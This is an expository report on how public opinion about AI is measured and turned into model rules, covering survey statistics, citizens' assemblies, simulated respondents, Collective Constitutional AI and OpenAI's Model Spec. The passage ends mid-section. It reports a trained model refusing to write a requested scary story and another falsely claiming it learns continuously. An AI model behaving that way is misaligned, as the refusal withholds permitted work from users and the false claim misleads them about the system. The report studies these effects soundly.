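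Researchers can also publish their full interview guides, questionnaires and briefing material, which lets other people find biases, though it doesn't remove them. Quinnipiac already prints the exact wording of its questions next to the results, so readers can tell that its two questions about jobs cover different things. Outsiders know the exact wording of Anthropic's magic wand question only because participants saved their conversations. An AI interviewer also makes up most of its follow-up questions during the interview, so readers would need transcripts as well as the guide, and a company can't release 80,508 transcripts without risking participants' privacy.

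## Whom each method represents

Researchers learn only what the people who answer their questions think, so whom they should ask depends on their purpose. A legislator who wants to know what share of voters support licensing AI companies needs a sample that mirrors the electorate. A company looking for harms it has overlooked needs a range of views, and would learn more from ten people with different worries than from a thousand who all worry about their jobs. An assembly's organisers want every group to have a voice, so they need members even from groups too small to noticeably affect a survey's percentages.

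Surveys are best at measuring how common a view is, interviews at finding the range of views, and mini-publics at letting groups express their views. A study that serves one purpose well can be useless for another. Kornet's interviews with three activists can't show what share of Canadians fear explosions at chemical plants. But a random sample of 1,000 Canadians would almost certainly include nobody from the reserve where Ada Lockridge lived, so it would miss the people with the most reason to fear an explosion.

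### How precise a random sample is

If researchers draw n people at random and a share p of them gives a certain answer, the margin of error is approximately:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for evenly split opinion (p = 0.5), where it is widest. At that split, it is about 15 percentage points for 40 people, the size of the Swiss assembly, and 7 points for 202, the size of the national sample in Stanford's poll on the Colorado law. If 24 out of 40 randomly chosen people wanted a tax on AI companies, support in the whole population could easily be anywhere from 45% to 75%. Halving the margin takes four times as many people.

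The formula is only a guide for a mini-public, because it assumes that chance alone decides who takes part. Quotas can make a panel slightly more precise than the formula suggests, since they prevent lopsided draws such as 30 men and 10 women. But volunteering can make it much less accurate, because people who give up four days to discuss AI may think differently about it from those who don't. Members also influence one another, so their 40 final votes are not independent.

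Random surveys also depend on people's willingness to take part. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center invited 5,854 members of its panel, and 5,119 (87%) took part. The response rate falls to 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. Pew still has an advantage over an opt-in poll because it chose whom to approach, so people with strong feelings about AI couldn't volunteer themselves.

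### Why size does not cure self-selection

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng compares sampling to tasting soup. A spoonful is enough to judge a pot of any size, provided the cook has stirred it. In Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, the error of a sample average is the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, σ measures how much people's views differ (0.5 for an evenly split yes-or-no question), and ρ is the correlation between holding a view and taking part. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to zero, but nothing does when people choose whether to take part.

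Meng estimated from a large survey of the 2016 US presidential election that ρ was about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were very slightly less likely than others to report their choice. If 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, had reported their choice with the same bias, the second term would be about 10 and the error would be 0.005 × 10 × 0.5, or 2.5 percentage points. A random sample of 400 people has a typical error of the same size.

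If volunteers differ from the public by 10 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, a huge number of them is about as accurate as 25 people drawn at random. The typical squared error of a random sample of n people is 0.25/n. The volunteers' squared error is 0.1², or 0.01, however many of them there are. The two are equal when n = 0.25/0.01 = 25.

| Difference between volunteers and the public | Random sample with the same typical error |
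|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,500 people |
| 2 points | 625 people |
| 5 points | 100 people |
| 10 points | 25 people |
| 20 points | 6 people |

Anthropic's 80,508 interviewees were volunteers from among Claude's users. Nobody knows how much they differ from the general public on any particular question. If, for example, 60% of them expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 50% of the public, the study would be about as accurate a guide to public opinion as a random sample of 25 people. With only 100 volunteers, it would have matched a random sample of about 20, so the other 80,000 would have added the equivalent of five random respondents. They would also have shrunk the calculated margin of error from 10 points to 0.3, making a wrong answer look almost exact. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

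The correlation needed for a 10-point error gets smaller as the population grows. If Anthropic's interviewees were used to represent the world's roughly six billion adults, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.0007 would produce an error that large.

Errors of this size do happen. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a benchmark for COVID-19 vaccination among people aged 18 to 59, and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points. Most of the surveys overestimated the rate. Vaccinated people may have been more willing to take part, but some unvaccinated people may also have lied, so self-selection may not explain the whole error. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey of Facebook users in India, with about 25,000 respondents a week, overestimated vaccination by 37% on average, while a survey roughly a tenth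 of the size was off by 14%.

Health officials could check those surveys against vaccination records, just as Meng could check polls against election results. Researchers can't work out ρ from the sample itself, because it contains no information about people outside it. Opinions about AI are harder to check because there is no official count of them. The best available check would be to put some of Anthropic's questions to a probability sample that includes people who never use AI.

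None of this matters if the aim is to learn what Claude's users want, although those who accepted the invitation may differ from those who ignored it. The large sample is also more likely to include rare views. If one user in 10,000 holds an unusual hope, about eight interviewees should hold it. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. In a country where few people can afford a computer, Claude users are probably less typical of the population than they are in the United States, so part of any difference between the two countries' answers may come from who has an account.

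Some respondents to opt-in surveys may not be giving their own views. Pew Research Center calculates that someone running five AI bots, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, could in theory make $30,000 a month. A cheat on Pew's own panel, where members answer fewer than two surveys a month, would make about $22 a month. Polling firms try to remove bogus respondents. Mercer (2026) found in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* that this generally improves the data, but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

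### What a few dozen interviews can find

A few dozen interviews may be enough to discover that a view exists. If 5% of people hold a view, the chance that at least one of n randomly chosen people holds it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 95% for 60 interviews.

| Number of interviews | View held by 1% | View held by 5% | View held by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% | 49% |
| 6 | 6% | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 26% | 79% | more than 99% |
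| 60 | 45% | 95% | more than 99% |

These figures assume that researchers draw people at random and that everyone who holds the view mentions it. If only half of them mentioned it, a view held by 5% of people would have about a 78% chance of coming up in 60 interviews. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to ask follow-up questions, particularly of shy respondents.

The 60 interviews in the Budapest study were all with students, so they couldn't have revealed a hope that only pensioners hold. Researchers who want to find the range of views can do better than a random sample by seeking out people who are likely to disagree with each other. Six interviews with a priest, a farmer, a coder, a carer, a soldier and a pensioner would probably reveal more kinds of fear than six with randomly chosen people. Choosing people this way rules out claims about percentages, but six interviews are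 too few to support those anyway.

### Selection by lot, and the people who decline

Organisers of a citizens' assembly usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Typically only 2% to 5% respond, and groups such as college graduates are over-represented among the respondents, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021).

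Organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, to make the panel match the public. But quotas give volunteers unequal chances of being selected. Suppose 40% of the public are graduates, but 120 of 200 volunteers are. A panel of 40 that matched the public would have 16 graduates and 24 non-graduates. Each of the 120 graduates would have a 13% chance of a place, and each of the 80 non-graduates a 30% chance.

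When an assembly has six or seven quotas, some volunteers may have almost no chance of being selected. If graduates, city dwellers and people over 60 all volunteer in large numbers, a retired professor who lives in a city would take up a scarce place in each of three quotas. Older selection methods added members one at a time and mostly tried to avoid breaking a quota later. Flanigan and colleagues tested a widely used one, LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In one of them, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 places. An equal chance would have been 6.4%, but LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of 0.03% or less.

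Their own algorithm, LEXIMIN, works with whole panels instead of adding one person at a time. It builds a collection of panels that meet the quotas, then sets the probability of choosing each panel so that the volunteer with the lowest chance of selection has as high a chance as possible. It then does the same for the volunteer with the next lowest chance, and so on. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, this raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. In a typical assembly, LEGACY gave nearly half of the volunteers a lower chance than LEXIMIN gave anyone.

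Volunteers can also check the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers converted the result into 1,000 numbered panels and used lottery machines to pick one live. A volunteer on 47 of the panels could see that they had a 4.7% chance of being chosen.

LEXIMIN evens out the chances of selection only among volunteers, so the 95% or more of invitees who never reply still have no chance of being chosen. Quotas correct only for characteristics that the organisers measure, so a panel could match the census on age, sex and education and still have too many people who trust experts, have free weekends or find AI interesting.

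Quotas can correct some of the bias in who volunteers, as the Swiss assembly shows. People with a university-level education made up 44% of survey respondents, 49% of those who volunteered for the assembly and, after the weighted draw, 37.5% of its 40 members. People on the political right were less willing to volunteer. Those who placed themselves at 8 or above on a scale from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right) made up 11% of survey respondents, 7% of volunteers and 8% of members (three people). The EPFL AI Center also says the technical subject may have put off people who felt they didn't know enough about AI, and it doesn't list familiarity with AI among the criteria for its draw.

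Three people from a group can still make an argument that nobody else on the panel would have thought of, which may be enough if the aim is to give that group a voice. Smaller groups may have nobody on the panel. If 1% of the population is blind, about two-thirds of randomly drawn panels of 40 would have no blind member. Organisers can't set a quota for every small group, but they could invite a few people from these groups to speak to the panel as witnesses.

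### People whom all the methods miss

Several groups are largely absent from all three kinds of study. About a quarter of the world's people don't use the internet. Anthropic's interviewer couldn't reach them, and even the Swiss organisers, who sent invitations by post, used an online questionnaire. NORC interviews some people by telephone, but few pollsters go to that expense. AI could still take offline people's jobs or decide whether they get a loan, though they may have little to say about chatbots. Samples of household addresses also leave out people in prison and most people in nursing homes.

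The US polls described earlier surveyed adults, and the Swiss questionnaire went to people aged 16 and over. A child who is ten in 2026 will be 30 in 2046, the year Denise was asked to imagine, and will live with the results of today's decisions about AI for longer than almost anyone in these studies. Denise expressed fear for her daughter, whose own view may differ. Researchers could interview children with their parents' consent, although younger ones might struggle to imagine a whole society.

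Future generations can't be asked, so people alive now have to speak for them. In 2015, organisers in the Japanese town of Yahaba had some residents discuss its future as if they were living in 2060. This can make people think further ahead, but they are still guessing what future residents would want. The limitation matters more for transformative AI than for most subjects because, as Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argued, changes that large are irreversible in practice.

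The methods also leave out whole countries. The Ipsos survey covers 32 and omits more than 150. Most of the polls described so far included only Americans, and Stanford's 2025 forums added only India. Combining the methods can't fill these gaps, because they tend to miss the same people. A farm worker without internet access, spare time or much schooling is unlikely to have a Claude account, join an online panel or agree to spend two weekends with professors.

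### Language models as stand-ins for respondents

Some researchers have tried asking a language model how people would answer instead of asking them. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea of a "silicon sample" to work by Argyle and colleagues, who gave a model demographic descriptions of Americans and reproduced overall patterns in political surveys. Critics soon found that such answers could misrepresent differences within and between groups, and could change with the order of the answer options.

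In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy of sixteen models with the same calculation used to show that a biased crowd of volunteers is worth 25 people. They gave each model a question and a description of the population, and asked what percentage had chosen each answer. A model is worth 20 respondents if its average squared error equals that of an estimate from 20 people drawn at random.

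| Source of the estimate, for 961 older survey questions | Worth in random respondents |
|---|---|
| Assuming that every answer is equally popular | 4 |
| Another population's real answers to the same question | 10 |
| One language model | 6 to 23, depending on the model |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 |

The models may have seen some of these results in training. On a well-known American survey, the best one, Claude Fable 5.2, was as accurate as a random sample of 345 people, but on the other six survey programmes it only matched samples of 13 to 79. Bang and colleagues therefore also used 250 questions from polls conducted after the models were trained. On these, the models matched random samples of 7 to 49 people, and a sample of 49 has a margin of error of 14 points. The figures were this high partly because most of the new polls came from the United States and western Europe, where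 models do better.

Combining models barely helped because they make the same mistakes. When the best model missed a figure by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. A researcher who takes agreement between two models as confirmation will often be misled. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's total squared error.

Models are more useful when combined with real answers. If researchers weight the two properly, a model as accurate as a sample of 23 respondents improves a survey as much as 23 more respondents would. That would hardly matter to a poll of 1,000, whose margin of error would shrink from 3.10 to 3.06 points, but it could help with a small group. Bang and colleagues also gave the best model the real overall result of each question and asked it to estimate the answers of 20 groups, defined by characteristics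 such as age, party and ideology. Its estimates became as accurate as a sample of 163 group members, up from 27, mainly because the model could estimate roughly how far each group tends to differ from the average.

Such information can go out of date. A model trained on polls from 2023 might not reflect that liberals now worry more than conservatives about AI ending humanity. Bang and colleagues' new polls mostly covered politics around a US election, so their results don't show how well models predict answers about transformative AI, a subject with few earlier polls.

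Studies of *digital twins*, simulations built from the profiles of real individuals, have been less encouraging. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, written for the Pew Research Center, Smith (2026) reports that surveys of twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The twins also exaggerated differences between groups and made some answers look almost universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) describes another study, which found that twins don't yet reproduce the views of the particular people they are modelled on. Pew's verdict is compatible with the milder-sounding one from Bang and colleagues, because a method worth a few dozen respondents can be impressive for a computer program but still poor for a national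 poll.

Simulation is even less suited to finding the range of views. The Pew Research Center summarizes the research as showing that AI estimates stereotype groups and understate how much people disagree. A researcher who interviewed a thousand simulated nurses might hear the typical nurse's worries many times and never hear an unusual one that would make a real interview worthwhile. Interviewing simulated nurses also doesn't give real nurses a voice, because nobody has consulted them.

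Models do worst at simulating people in places where surveys are scarce, though the people whom other methods miss are the ones researchers are most tempted to simulate. On the African, Latin American and global question sets, even the best model's answers were only as useful as those from 13 to 17 respondents. Researchers could measure that error because people in those places had answered the questions, but they have nobody to ask whether a model is right about what a child born in 2070 would want from AI.

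## Turning public answers into rules for AI systems

A developer who wants an AI system to follow the public's wishes has to turn people's answers into an alignment target, such as a list of written rules. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 with rules that about a thousand Americans had voted on. Later projects have recorded people's views in more detail. But researchers and AI models still have to interpret the answers, and AI companies still decide which rules their products follow.

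### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude partly through *Constitutional AI*, which uses a written list of principles called a constitution. The company compiled its 2023 list itself, drawing on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that replaced this list with one from the public.

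The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk answers. The sample therefore left out Americans who took no interest in AI.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote 30 times before adding a statement. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275.

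The researchers chose statements that had high agreement across two groups, rather than simply the most popular ones. Software had sorted participants into these groups by how they voted, and one group was nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement's score was the share who agreed in one group multiplied by the share who agreed in the other, and the cut-off was 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about 83% of all participants would support it, but it would fail with a score of 0.57 (0.95 × 0.60). A statement with 86% support in both groups would pass with 0.74.

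*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring stops a large group from outvoting a smaller one only if the software has identified the smaller group. Blind participants, for example, would not be protected if they were scattered across both groups.

The scoring also removed the most contested ideas, including a statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The final list therefore gives a model no guidance when individual liberty and the common good conflict.

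The researchers set the cut-off so that the public list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They then merged similar statements and reworded each one as an instruction for comparing two answers, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

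At least nine of Huang and colleagues' 21 starting statements reappear almost word for word in the public constitution, including five based on Anthropic's own principles. The researchers think it unlikely that the starting statements made much difference. Participants did vote for the ones that reappear, and somebody would probably have proposed a rule against racism anyway. But some of the overlap between the public constitution and Anthropic's exists because the researchers put Anthropic's ideas into the starting statements.

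### What changed in the model

The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. During training, a language model compared two answers at a time and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The model being trained then became more likely to give answers like the one picked.

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people who talked to both found them about equally helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. The other model scored 22 points higher on a safety rating, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The paper calls this rating "harmlessness" in its text and "harmfulness" in its table, so it isn't clear which model was rated safer.

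The public model's answers to opinion-poll questions were slightly less like those of Americans, whether liberal or conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. If so, the model was doing what participants had asked, since they wanted an impartial assistant rather than one that shared their politics. A developer who trained a model to imitate the public's opinions would have missed that preference.

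Some principles had effects that the people who voted for them may not have wanted. One was "Choose the response that is least scary". When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. Another principle favoured answers that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model said it was designed to learn continuously, while the other model correctly said its training was fixed. The public constitution also asks for truthfulness, but it has no rule for resolving conflicts between principles.

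These examples show that the constitutions probably affected the models, but Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow individual principles.

Anthropic has since replaced its list of principles with a long document about Claude's character and values. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic staff and outside reviewers for their contributions and list several Claude models as co-authors. Lawfare welcomed the document's openness to public comment but questioned whether outsiders would have real authority to amend it.

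### The moral graph

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that principles written by the public, such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", are too vague to guide a model. They propose asking people about the values behind their own choices instead.

Five hundred Americans, who as a group matched the population on age, sex and political affiliation, each picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do. In another, a parent wanted a ten-year-old to do his homework. The third was about the weapons used by the rioters of 6 January 2021.

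A chatbot built on GPT-4 interviewed participants about what a good reply should take into account. If someone answered with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", it asked what they paid attention to when they made similar choices themselves. It then summarised each participant's answers on a *values card*, which they could edit. One card might cover whether the reply helps the girl find people with more life experience, and another whether it lets her decide without pressure. Replies are much easier to check against criteria like these than against "good qualities". Almost all participants (97%) produced a card.

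GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. When most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. This *moral graph* had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, to find the wisest values. PageRank gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that other arrows point to.

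On the abortion question, a value called "Informed Autonomy" rose to the top as the researchers included more participants' votes. Women who had considered an abortion had expressed it more often than any other value. When the researchers simply counted votes, it slipped slightly. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method finds people with relevant experience without anyone appointing experts, though it is only one case.

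Afterwards, 89% of participants said their own value had ended up in a fair position, which is encouraging because the topics were so divisive. But the researchers had designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have been approving a persuasive story. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they could have measured by giving half the participants an equally persuasive story in which the person moved in the opposite direction. They also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody could tell whether people would like the resulting model.

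### Public judgments and OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's grants for experiments in public input helped pay for the moral graph. The company then set up a team to build public views into its own products, according to OODA Loop. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) compared the views of about 1,000 people with the company's *Model Spec*, its published description of how it wants its models to behave.

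The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each person looked at between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. They did this without reading the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If this is the share of answer pairs that people and the model ranked in the same order, random guessing would have produced 50%. The figure would be easier to interpret with a measure of how often participants agreed with one another. It may overstate support for the Model Spec, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and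 conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used these disagreements to draft changes, some written by a researcher and others by an AI model. The researcher noticed that participants wanted models to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. Staff then reviewed the drafts and adopted some. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes one of these changes, which clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, regardless of the politician or party.

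OpenAI rejected proposals to allow custom political content and erotica because of the risks, according to *Positive Alignment* (2026). OwnYourAI describes the decision on erotica as a postponement until OpenAI had better safeguards. The company had some reason to overrule participants, who had judged each answer in isolation and hadn't been asked to consider children's safety or mass political manipulation. But it didn't ask them afterwards whether the changes it adopted were what they had meant.

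Later work has looked more closely at people's reasons. *CoVal* (2026), by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI, pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria for a good answer, so others can see why a crowd preferred one answer to another. Scores based on these criteria also predicted rankings that the team hadn't used to produce them.

People can use the same word for different wishes, so their reasons matter. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written answers from 75 countries and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, but people defined it in different ways. They also disagreed about how human-like AI should be and whether it should have guardrails, so a single set of rules can't satisfy everyone on those two questions.

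### From time with family to a training rule

Some people first told Anthropic's AI interviewer that they wanted to automate their email, but Anthropic found that they really wanted more time with their families. The table shows the steps by which this hope could become a training rule. The first two steps come from Anthropic's study, and the rest are invented.

| Step | Result | Who has to interpret |
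|---|---|---|
| Interview | A wish to automate email becomes a wish for time with family | The AI interviewer, when it chooses what to ask next |
| Coding | The category "time freedom" | Claude, which has to pick one main hope per person |
| Choosing a behaviour | "The AI should save people time" | A researcher |
| Writing a principle | "Choose the response that saves the user the most time" | A researcher |
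| Comparing answers | Drafting all 40 replies tonight beats drafting the five urgent ones and leaving the rest until tomorrow | The AI model that judges answers during training |
| Everyday use | A lonely user who wants to talk gets a brisk reply | The trained model, in a situation nobody planned for |

Each step looks reasonable, but the person who wanted an evening with her mother now has 40 drafts to check. The biggest leap is from "time freedom" to a behaviour, because the same hope could support a rule that the AI should suggest leaving work until morning, or that it should never prolong a conversation for its own sake. The Model Spec already contains something close to the second rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company commits itself not to optimise answers for time on its site that doesn't benefit the user.

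The hope may also be impossible to fulfil with a training rule. A freelance programmer in France told Anthropic's interviewer that AI hadn't changed their balance of work and rest, because the pace of work kept rising. An employer who assigns more email because AI speeds it up will cancel out the gain, however well the AI behaves. Researchers could catch many such errors by showing the original interviewees the two answers in the fifth row and asking which one they had in mind.

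### Popular rules can be wrong

People can want something that is wrong. In 1958, Gallup found that only 4% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. An assistant that followed majority opinion at the time would have advised such couples to separate.

Huang and colleagues cite a reply from the philosopher Iason Gabriel. He argues that because people will go on disagreeing about morality, developers should look for principles that are widely considered fair, rather than try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. A fair procedure is one way to find such principles. Moreover, the usual alternative to asking the public is to rely on a company's staff, who can also share the prejudices of their time.

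This is a good reason to consult the public, but not to adopt whatever it says. The voters of 1958 could have followed a fair procedure and still produced a cruel rule. Developers can protect basic rights from being voted away, as many countries' constitutions do, but somebody then has to decide which rights to protect.

### When majorities go round in a circle

A group may have no consistent preference even if each member's wishes are reasonable. Suppose a user asks an AI for instructions for a five-day fast, and three voters rank the ways it could respond.

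| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refuse | Warn | Comply |
| Ben | Warn | Comply | Refuse |
| Cara | Comply | Refuse | Warn |

Here "warn" means giving the instructions with a warning, and "comply" means giving them without one. Ana thinks long fasts are dangerous. Ben wants people to get the information and be told the risks. Cara thinks adults can decide for themselves. But if a fast is too dangerous for instructions without a warning, she thinks the AI should refuse rather than rely on a warning that nobody reads.

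Ana and Cara prefer refusing to warning, Ana and Ben prefer warning to complying, and Ben and Cara prefer complying to refusing. So whichever option the AI takes, two of the three voters agree on another they would prefer.

The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. It gives whoever sets the order of votes power over the result. If the group first chooses between refusing and warning, refusing wins but then loses to complying. If it first chooses between warning and complying, warning wins but then loses to refusing. If it first chooses between complying and refusing, complying wins but then loses to warning.

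In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always give a consistent group ranking and meet a few modest conditions. These include that no single person decides everything, and that the group's order for any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Common training methods can hide the problem. Many datasets record which of two answers a person preferred, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many of them assume what is called a Bradley–Terry model. This gives each answer a score, *s*, and predicts how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

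P(A preferred to B) = e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B))

With these three voters, each option beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin. The best-fitting scores are therefore equal, so the model predicts a 50% chance for each option in every pair. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people didn't care what the AI did, even though all three had firm views.

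Cycles may be uncommon in practice. The moral graph contained only one small cycle. In the Polis vote, the gap between agreement and disagreement on a typical statement was about 75 percentage points, but participants voted on each statement separately, so no cycle could have appeared. They could still approve rules that clash. For example, the public constitution contains one rule to choose the answer that is most helpful to the user and another to choose the answer that least encourages unlawful acts.

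A company can sometimes avoid the problem by letting Ana, Ben and Cara each choose their own setting. That might work for fasting advice, but not for bomb-making instructions, because other people would bear the consequences.

### Wishes that depend on today's products

People tend to want what they think they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster compared this to the fable of the fox who decides that grapes he can't reach are sour. Most of Anthropic's interviewees said AI had already taken a step towards what they wanted, which suggests that current products had influenced many of their hopes. A company that trains its next model to meet those hopes may learn only how to improve what it already sells.

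Researchers can introduce the same limit. Huang and colleagues removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot they were training could not report anything. Some AI agents can now send emails, so whether they should report illegal activity has become a serious question, but the participants' votes can't help answer it.

Still, a wish that changes with experience isn't necessarily distorted. Someone who has used a chatbot for a year may know much better what she wants from one. The practical remedy is to ask people again as the technology changes. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that publicly owned AI models have constitutions that people draft, test, criticise and revise in repeated rounds.

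### People affected by AI who don't use it

Someone who never uses a chatbot can still lose a flat because a landlord's AI rejected her application. Interviews with a company's users leave her out, and the Polis experiment's filter would also have excluded her if she had no interest in AI. Researchers can recruit non-users, but they also have to ask the right question. People may like an AI that tailors a campaign message to each voter when they imagine writing the message, but feel differently when they imagine receiving it. In this case OpenAI protected non-users by overruling the people it had consulted.

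### Who controls the process

Public input has the least influence on the most important rules. OpenAI divides the Model Spec into hard rules, which nobody using its models can override, and defaults, which users can change. It said it was less likely to adopt public proposals for rules higher in this hierarchy. It also chose the prompts participants saw, and its staff approve the final text. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) therefore distinguishes alignment from collective control, which also depends on who takes part, at which stage, and how much influence their input has. A company could train a model that perfectly matched the public's answers without giving the public any control over the questions.

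Companies can argue that they are responsible for harm their products cause, so they can't promise to adopt whatever a thousand people prefer. They also know about risks that participants never see. These are good reasons to keep a veto, but they don't justify using it without explanation. Before collecting answers, a company could promise to publish a response to every proposal that wins a set level of support. Neither OpenAI's study nor Anthropic's experiment included such a promise, though both released data that outsiders can check.

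Readers can at least compare the Model Spec with what OpenAI's models do. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that the big AI companies have explored democratic methods but not meaningfully adopted them. That seems broadly fair, although OpenAI did change some of the Model Spec's wording.

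*Living constitutions* claims that public ownership gives a constitution "a democratic legitimacy that commercially developed AI cannot claim". But a ministry can choose convenient questions to ask the public as easily as a company can. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues more generally that collective methods can fall short of democratic legitimacy because there are so many ways to choose, measure and combine people's values.

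### What public answers can support

Public answers are most useful for finding concerns that developers have overlooked. The people who asked for better access for users with disabilities identified a gap in Anthropic's constitution, and they would have been right even if only three people had raised it. Long interviews and open questions suit this purpose.

Defaults need better samples because they should suit as many people as possible. Rankings of real answers, like those OpenAI collected, are better evidence than votes on abstract principles, since few people voting for a principle like "least scary" would guess that it might rule out ghost stories. Mistakes in defaults are also fairly easy to fix, because users can change a default they dislike and a company can revise it within months.

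Before deciding on a contested rule, such as whether an AI should report a user to the police, participants have to weigh one harm against another and hear from people on both sides. Neither the Polis vote nor OpenAI's rankings involved this. A mini-public of the kind Stanford ran with AI companies suits this better, provided its members can reject the product as well as set conditions for it. If the members remain evenly divided, the developer will still have to choose, and should say that the public didn't settle the matter.

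None of this evidence is strong enough to determine the aims of a very powerful system. Participants in the Polis experiment were told they were choosing rules for a chatbot that could answer questions, write essays and code, and perhaps help with research. They approved a principle against AI that would "control, rule, or lead humans", but nobody asked whether that ruled out an AI that ran a power grid or managed a country's economy. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent AI could one day extend the moral graph while people checked its reasoning. But their experiment didn't establish whether people could tell a wiser value from a well-told story, and a superintelligent AI would presumably tell much better stories than GPT-4.

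Public answers could more safely help set limits on such a system, for example which decisions must stay with people and which actions it must never take without permission. People can judge limits like these without knowing what the world will look like afterwards, and limits that preserve people's ability to change the rules also let them correct their own mistakes.

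## Whether the results can carry authority in public policy

A company that consults the public is choosing rules for its own product, whereas a government makes rules that everyone has to obey. People who never joined a panel or answered a poll can fairly ask why other people's answers should bind them. Governments can already learn a good deal about AI from all three methods. The case for letting a mini-public make decisions is much weaker, though a 2026 proposal would give a citizens' assembly a part in setting the global pace of AI development.

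### Informing, advising and deciding

Suppose a legislature is considering a licensing law for AI companies. Public answers could play three different roles.

| Role | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Informing | Legislators learn from a poll that 60% of voters support licensing | Accuracy |
| Advising | A citizens' assembly recommends licensing, and legislators consider it | Accuracy, a fair process and a duty to respond |
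| Deciding | The assembly's vote turns licensing into law | Accuracy, a fair process and a mandate |

A *mandate* is authority from the people a decision binds, usually given through an election or a referendum. Under a *duty to respond*, officials must say publicly which recommendations they accept and why they reject the others. An assembly needs a fair process even when it only gives advice, because legislators rely on its members' judgement.

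A good process doesn't by itself give its results power over policy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a grading scheme, the Democracy Levels, that separates how far people make a decision democratically from how well they do it. An excellent assembly that decision-makers can ignore would score well on quality but badly on how far the decision was democratic.

### Polls and interviews

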